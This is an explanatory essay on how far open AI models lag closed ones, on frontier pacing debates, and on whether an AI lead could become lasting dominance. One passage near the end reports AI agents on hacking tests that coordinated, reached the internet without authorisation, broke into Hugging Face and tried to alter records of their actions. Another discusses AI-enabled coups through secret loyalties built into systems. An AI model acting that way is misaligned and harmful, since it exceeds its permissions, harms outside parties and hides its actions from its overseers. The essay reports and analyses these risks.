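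The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then drops. Figures from release day therefore understate the typical lag. In Raschka's data, these figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the index's longer-term rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The frontier moved faster than that for part of the year, and faster progress means the same gap in points is a shorter lag in time.

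Other methods give other answers, and the choice of test seems to matter most:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months on METR's time horizon. At any moment, closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long.
- *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public data, but 8 to 10 months on those whose data are private.
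- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking and related skills than Epoch AI finds in general ability.
- Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* judges that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones.

The private benchmarks probably measure real ability better, since developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they have seen. The longer lag in hacking matters because hacking is one of the skills a leader could most easily use against others.

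Part of the disagreement also comes from measuring the lag in different directions. SemiAnalysis starts from a closed model and measures how long an open one takes to catch up. On its combination of four tests, open models didn't catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B came out more than a year later. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind. Both can be right, because Llama beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 86 to 75.7, which put it close to the newer closed models. Open models caught up with GPT-4o sooner, with DeepSeek V3 roughly matching it after about seven months.

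It is less clear whether the gap is now closing. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. METR's own estimate for frontier models is a doubling every 4.3 months, which would make the difference in growth rates much smaller. Mozilla also campaigns for open software, so it has a stake in the answer.

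The open laboratories' lag has been stable despite their far smaller budgets, which Interconnects calls a remarkable testament to them. In the simple model above, a developer with twice the chips gains two years over ten doublings, so something must have been closing the gap almost as fast as the closed laboratories' spending widened it. Published research, imitation and training on stronger models' outputs are the obvious candidates.

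That could change. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate, possibly by training models directly on feedback from their users, and treats the long-run contest as more about economics than ability. The record so far also comes from years in which most of the acceleration came from advances that every developer could copy, such as reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about a period in which the main cause is AI labour that one company keeps to itself.

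### Stronger models kept inside

All these figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

If a company delays every release by the same amount of time, the gap between its best internal model and its best public one grows as progress speeds up. With a three-month delay and improvement of 14 points a year, the internal model is 3.5 points ahead. If the pace doubles, the same three-month delay produces a gap of 7 points.

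Chan and colleagues point out that developers use the relevant systems internally first, and that AI could take over much of their research without outsiders seeing it. They want governments to require standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast algorithms improve. Without such reports, a rival or a government could mistake a large lead for a tie. Two companies that both hold models back could also be level with each other but far ahead of everyone else.

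### Would a leader spend its lead on caution?

A leading developer can slow down for about as long as its lead before rivals catch up. Safety researchers have often hoped that a leader would use its lead this way. A small test came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company will use the time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and has moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January.

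Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" given how close the companies are. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep looking for better algorithms during the delay, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

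If the estimate is right, Anthropic has given up very little of its lead, so the delay is weak evidence that a leader would accept a real loss of position. Even if the delay barely changes when AI becomes dangerous, it gives security and alignment teams six more weeks before the run starts, and anyone trying to steal the new model would face better defences.

Anthropic's other measure may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research that improves later models. This adds two weeks to each turn of the feedback loop, which lengthens a six-month turn by 8 percent and a six-week turn by a third, so the rule has more effect the faster the loop runs. The table shows Lifland's estimates of the median delay if the rule is in force throughout takeoff. The second row is for the version Amodei recommends for legislation, on the generous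 assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. If only six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability, as Häggström supposes, the waits add up to 12 weeks. Lifland's lower figures suggest that the actual delay would be even shorter, presumably because older models keep working during each wait.

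Competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support international tools for slowing down together. Fudan University describes a report that likewise concludes that a laboratory that paused by itself would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. Anthropic seems to have written this reasoning into its policy. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which relies on Axios, the company's revised promise to hold back dangerous AI applies only while it believes it has a significant lead. GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Anthropic on the Epoch index, so it is doubtful that this condition holds.

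Amodei argues for being in front because a leader can pull the industry towards safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that it could, but says the effect is weaker from second place.

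A slowdown that covers every developer would lengthen the leader's lead in time. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and rivals gain 24 points a year, which puts them four months behind. If all developers slow to half that pace, the same 8 points become an eight-month lead. The leader therefore has a commercial reason to want a general slowdown, whatever its other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose companies were behind, nevertheless responded favourably. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing has to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies, because occasional decisions to slow down aren't enough.

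A country's lead over its rivals may be too short to allow the caution people want. Amodei rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and argues that careful development can make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. They would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to it, and try to slow China down to gain more time.

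## Could a lead in AI become lasting economic or political dominance?

To dominate others, a country or company with the best AI would have to turn it into greater economic output or military strength, and then use that advantage to control them. The first step can fail if a developer sells its AI to everyone, since this may raise its customers' output more than its own. The second can fail if the weaker side can still defend itself. Russia produces only about 2 percent of world output, but its nuclear weapons stop much richer countries from dictating to it.

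### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls an advantage decisive if it would be enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his argument that gaining such an advantage depends on the size of the gap between projects. In his historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, a project with a lead of a few months finishes it before the next project begins. If takeoff lasts several years, several projects go through it at the same time, and the leader has to stay well ahead for longer.

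A larger leader needs a smaller productivity gain to dominate. In a reply published with the summary, Christiano estimates that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain. A reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the world's armies. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave the billion-dollar team smaller than those armies, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a very productive company's assets than to let the company steal theirs.

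Other readers discussed whether anyone has ever had a decisive advantage. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, but European diseases had weakened their opponents and large numbers of local rebels joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also use human allies, for instance by advising one side in a war. The conquests are a warning that a small force can take over a divided society, but we can't infer from them how much better its technology has to be.

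America's monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 is a more doubtful case. One reader thought America could have used it to dominate the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it. America didn't try, but Bostrom's definition covers only the ability to dominate, which an actor may be too cautious or too ethical to use.

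### Outgrowing the world without conquest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a peaceful route to the same position. If AI makes growth explosive, a country that grows faster than the rest will eventually produce most of the world's output. Suppose a country starts with 25 percent of world output, roughly America's current share, and its output doubles every year while everyone else's doubles every four years.

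| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | 25% | 36% | 49% | 61% | 73% | 82% | 88% | 96% | 98% |

The country's share passes 80 percent shortly before the end of the fifth year. The rest of the world has also become richer, with its output rising about 2.4-fold.

The result depends on how long the difference in growth rates lasts. If the other countries adopt the same technology two years later and then also double their output every year, the leader's share stops rising at 49 percent. If they adopt it six months later, the leader's share stops at 30 percent. Leads as short as today's would therefore bring little economic dominance in an economy that doubles once a year. If the leader's output doubled every month, though, a six-month lead would raise its share from 25 percent to 95 percent.

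Forethought's main argument is that the country with the largest economy could extend its lead even without better technology. In hyperbolic growth, an economy's growth rate rises with its size, so if countries developed in isolation, the largest would grow fastest. For example, two countries might start with 60 and 40 percent of world output and each grow at a rate proportional to its own output. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger one's share is 86 percent. Its share reaches 98 percent once it has grown a hundredfold. With a starting split of 51 to 49, those shares are 58 and 84 percent.

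Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If America, with 25 percent of world output, tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. America and its allies together already have that much. Forethought thinks America might also reach it alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give America 73 percent. But Britain is a single precedent, and its share fell again once other countries had industrialised.

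Even a country with more than half of world output would find it expensive to stop trading. America would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third, leaving their shares of world output unchanged. An economy that doubles every year would recover from such a loss in about 19 months. The leader could reduce its losses by cutting ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. But assuming equal losses favors the leader. If it depended on foreign chip-making machines more than others depended on its AI, it could lose its majority after a break.

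### Copying and foreign ownership

Forethought thinks the most convincing objection to lasting dominance is that followers can copy the leader. Followers can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 partly by copying American training techniques, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar models easier to build, even though OpenAI hadn't published its method. Foreign companies can also take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

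To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales. The American government has shown some willingness to do so. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), it temporarily imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of the model's hacking abilities, days after its release. Keeping such controls in place across the whole economy for years would be much harder. Forethought expects American companies to compete fiercely for foreign customers, and many Americans to object to excluding other democracies and making their own country poorer.

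The location of factories also works against the leader. AI that can do all intellectual work still needs machines, materials and, at first, human manual labor, and most of these are outside America. In Forethought's example, American AI tells German workers how to build better robots in German factories. An American company with a monopoly on the AI may collect most of the profit, but German companies may keep most of it if several American companies compete. In either case, the robots are in Germany and can build the next generation of robots there.

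American companies might gradually buy up factories abroad, so that Americans owned much of what other countries produced. America's share of world income would then exceed its share of world output. But America would have less control over these factories than over those at home, because foreign governments could still tax, regulate or seize them.

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Forethought doubts that this worry would deter a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy, or a single country whose government could stop any group from breaking away.

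Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. The most likely version is a US-led alliance that extends today's controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

### Could the lead become permanent?

Economic dominance could still be temporary. Once the leader approached the limits of technology, its growth would slow, and countries that were still improving could catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could avoid this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of the Sun's remaining energy could keep its dominance long after others had matched its technology.

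It is less clear that resources in space would make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only about 60 percent of those resources, especially if rivals understood what was at stake. It could claim much more only if being first brought a large advantage, and Forethought leaves open whether it would.

A leader could also use political control to make its position last. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The agency could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine. An actor with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop others from catching up, and better surveillance might then keep it in power forever.

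Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence about AI, because it has taken thousands of years and most of the recent steps were agreements between states rather than one state defeating the others. Bostrom also notes that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make central control harder.

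### Different explosions favour different countries

Who gains from an intelligence explosion depends on which of the feedback loops drives it, because each loop makes different things scarce.

| Where progress accelerates | What is scarce | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The best models and the chips already in data centres | Leading developers and the owners of their chips |
| Chip technology and production | Chip-making machines, factories and electricity | Chip makers, their suppliers and the countries where they operate |
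| Industry as a whole | Robots, factories, energy and materials | Countries with a lot of manufacturing and energy, and the owners of the factories |

A software explosion could concentrate capability in one company within months, without any new agreement with a foreign supplier.

Physical industry would take longer to expand than software. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, it would take years to produce millions of robots, even with a perfect design. At first, AI would mostly direct human workers. Unless the software leader could keep its lead for those years, it would have to share the gains with whoever controlled the workers, factories and energy.

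The country that leads in AI may not be the one that comes to dominate industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance. China is the obvious candidate because it has the world's largest manufacturing sector.

Binder argues that industrial strength would also become military strength more directly than it does now. Automated factories could produce weapons without defence workers, so a country with few people could field more firepower than one with a much larger population.

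### Who controls computing power now

If software comes first, the current distribution of chips strongly favours American companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, much of it in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

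The figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but doesn't expect it to come close to closing the gap. Chinese companies have become less dependent on American suppliers. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's sales.

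The five American companies thus had roughly 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined. In the standard model with λ = 0.6, that would make fully automated research about five times as fast, but only if the five pooled their chips. They compete with each other, and they use many of their chips for other work, such as advertising and search.

The companies that build the best AI often rent their chips from other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies a company whose models compete with its own. Renting out chips gives the owners some power over the leading developers, though contracts and the risk of losing a very large customer would discourage them from using it.

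Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Even with every AI chip in the world, OpenAI would therefore have had only seven to ten times as much computing power. But its rivals would have had none, which would have mattered more for dominance than the increase.

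Control over the supply of new chips is more widely spread. American companies design most AI chips, but they rely heavily on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them, and TSMC relies on ASML's machines. If an intelligence explosion took several years, these suppliers' governments could demand a share of the benefits or refuse to cooperate, but the suppliers would matter little if it took only a few months on existing chips.

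### Power without other people's cooperation

AI could also concentrate power inside a country. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey orders and officials who carry out policies, and coups can fail because too many of them refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. Military and political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, such as military robots. Forethought adds that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking.

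Seizing power within a country doesn't require an AI lead over the rest of the world. A president attempting a coup would need better AI than the courts, the legislature and the opposition, but not better AI than China. The spread of AI between countries therefore offers little protection against a coup. A successful coup could even remove one of the main obstacles to the country outgrowing the rest of the world, since a small group with obedient AI could block the trade and sales that spread technology abroad.

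The change could also happen gradually and legally. Binder argues that governments have been accountable partly because they needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this dependence. He compares such governments to states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their people. But Norway is rich in oil and still democratic, having had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Automation would remove one reason for rulers to listen to citizens, so existing institutions would matter more.

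Chan and colleagues argue that those institutions might fail, because checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others. For instance, an agency or company with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade a few key decision-makers. The researchers suggest giving different branches of government AI tools for checking one another, and requiring AI systems to follow the law. Both measures would have to be in place before anyone had a large advantage.

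Anyone who replaces people with AI also needs to be able to control it, which developers still can't do reliably. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents hacking tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated with each other, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. A leader who gave such systems command of an army might lose power to them.

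### Governments, rivals and time

Dominating the world would be much harder for a company than for a country, though Forethought considers it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more physical capital than everyone else combined. Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so a company starting with $1 trillion would need to double its capital about nine times. If it doubled every month, it could finish in nine months, perhaps before a rival caught up. Forethought expects one doubling a year soon after human-level AI arrives, and at that rate the company would need nine years. Forethought later added that faster doublings are more plausible if the company starts building after a software explosion, when its AI would be far more capable.

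The company's own government would probably intervene. According to Grace's summary, states may monitor or take over AI projects if they expect an intelligence explosion, and large projects are the easiest to find. Frontier developers now depend on enormous data centres, so they are easy to find and to shut down. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, however, Kokotajlo imagines a company that gains control of the government without fighting it, using AI to help with lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. The state would then protect the company from its rivals.

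The time it takes to build things is probably the strongest check on one country's lead over others. Binder expects an economy with human-level AI to take several years to double for the first time, because it would start with few robots and few of the machines that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. If the leader's whole economy in the earlier example followed that path before settling into yearly doublings, its share of world output would pass 80 percent after about ten years instead of five.

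Rivals could use those years to copy the technology, form a trading bloc or attack. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis, but a country that expected to become powerless would have a strong reason to consider it. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresee this could take or threaten pre-emptive action. They add that AI could make the world more stable if it helped defenders more than attackers.

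Even a lead that isn't decisive could provoke an attack, because rivals would act on what they feared it would become. A country that was peacefully outgrowing the others could promise to respect their sovereignty, but they would have to trust it to keep that promise once they could no longer enforce it.
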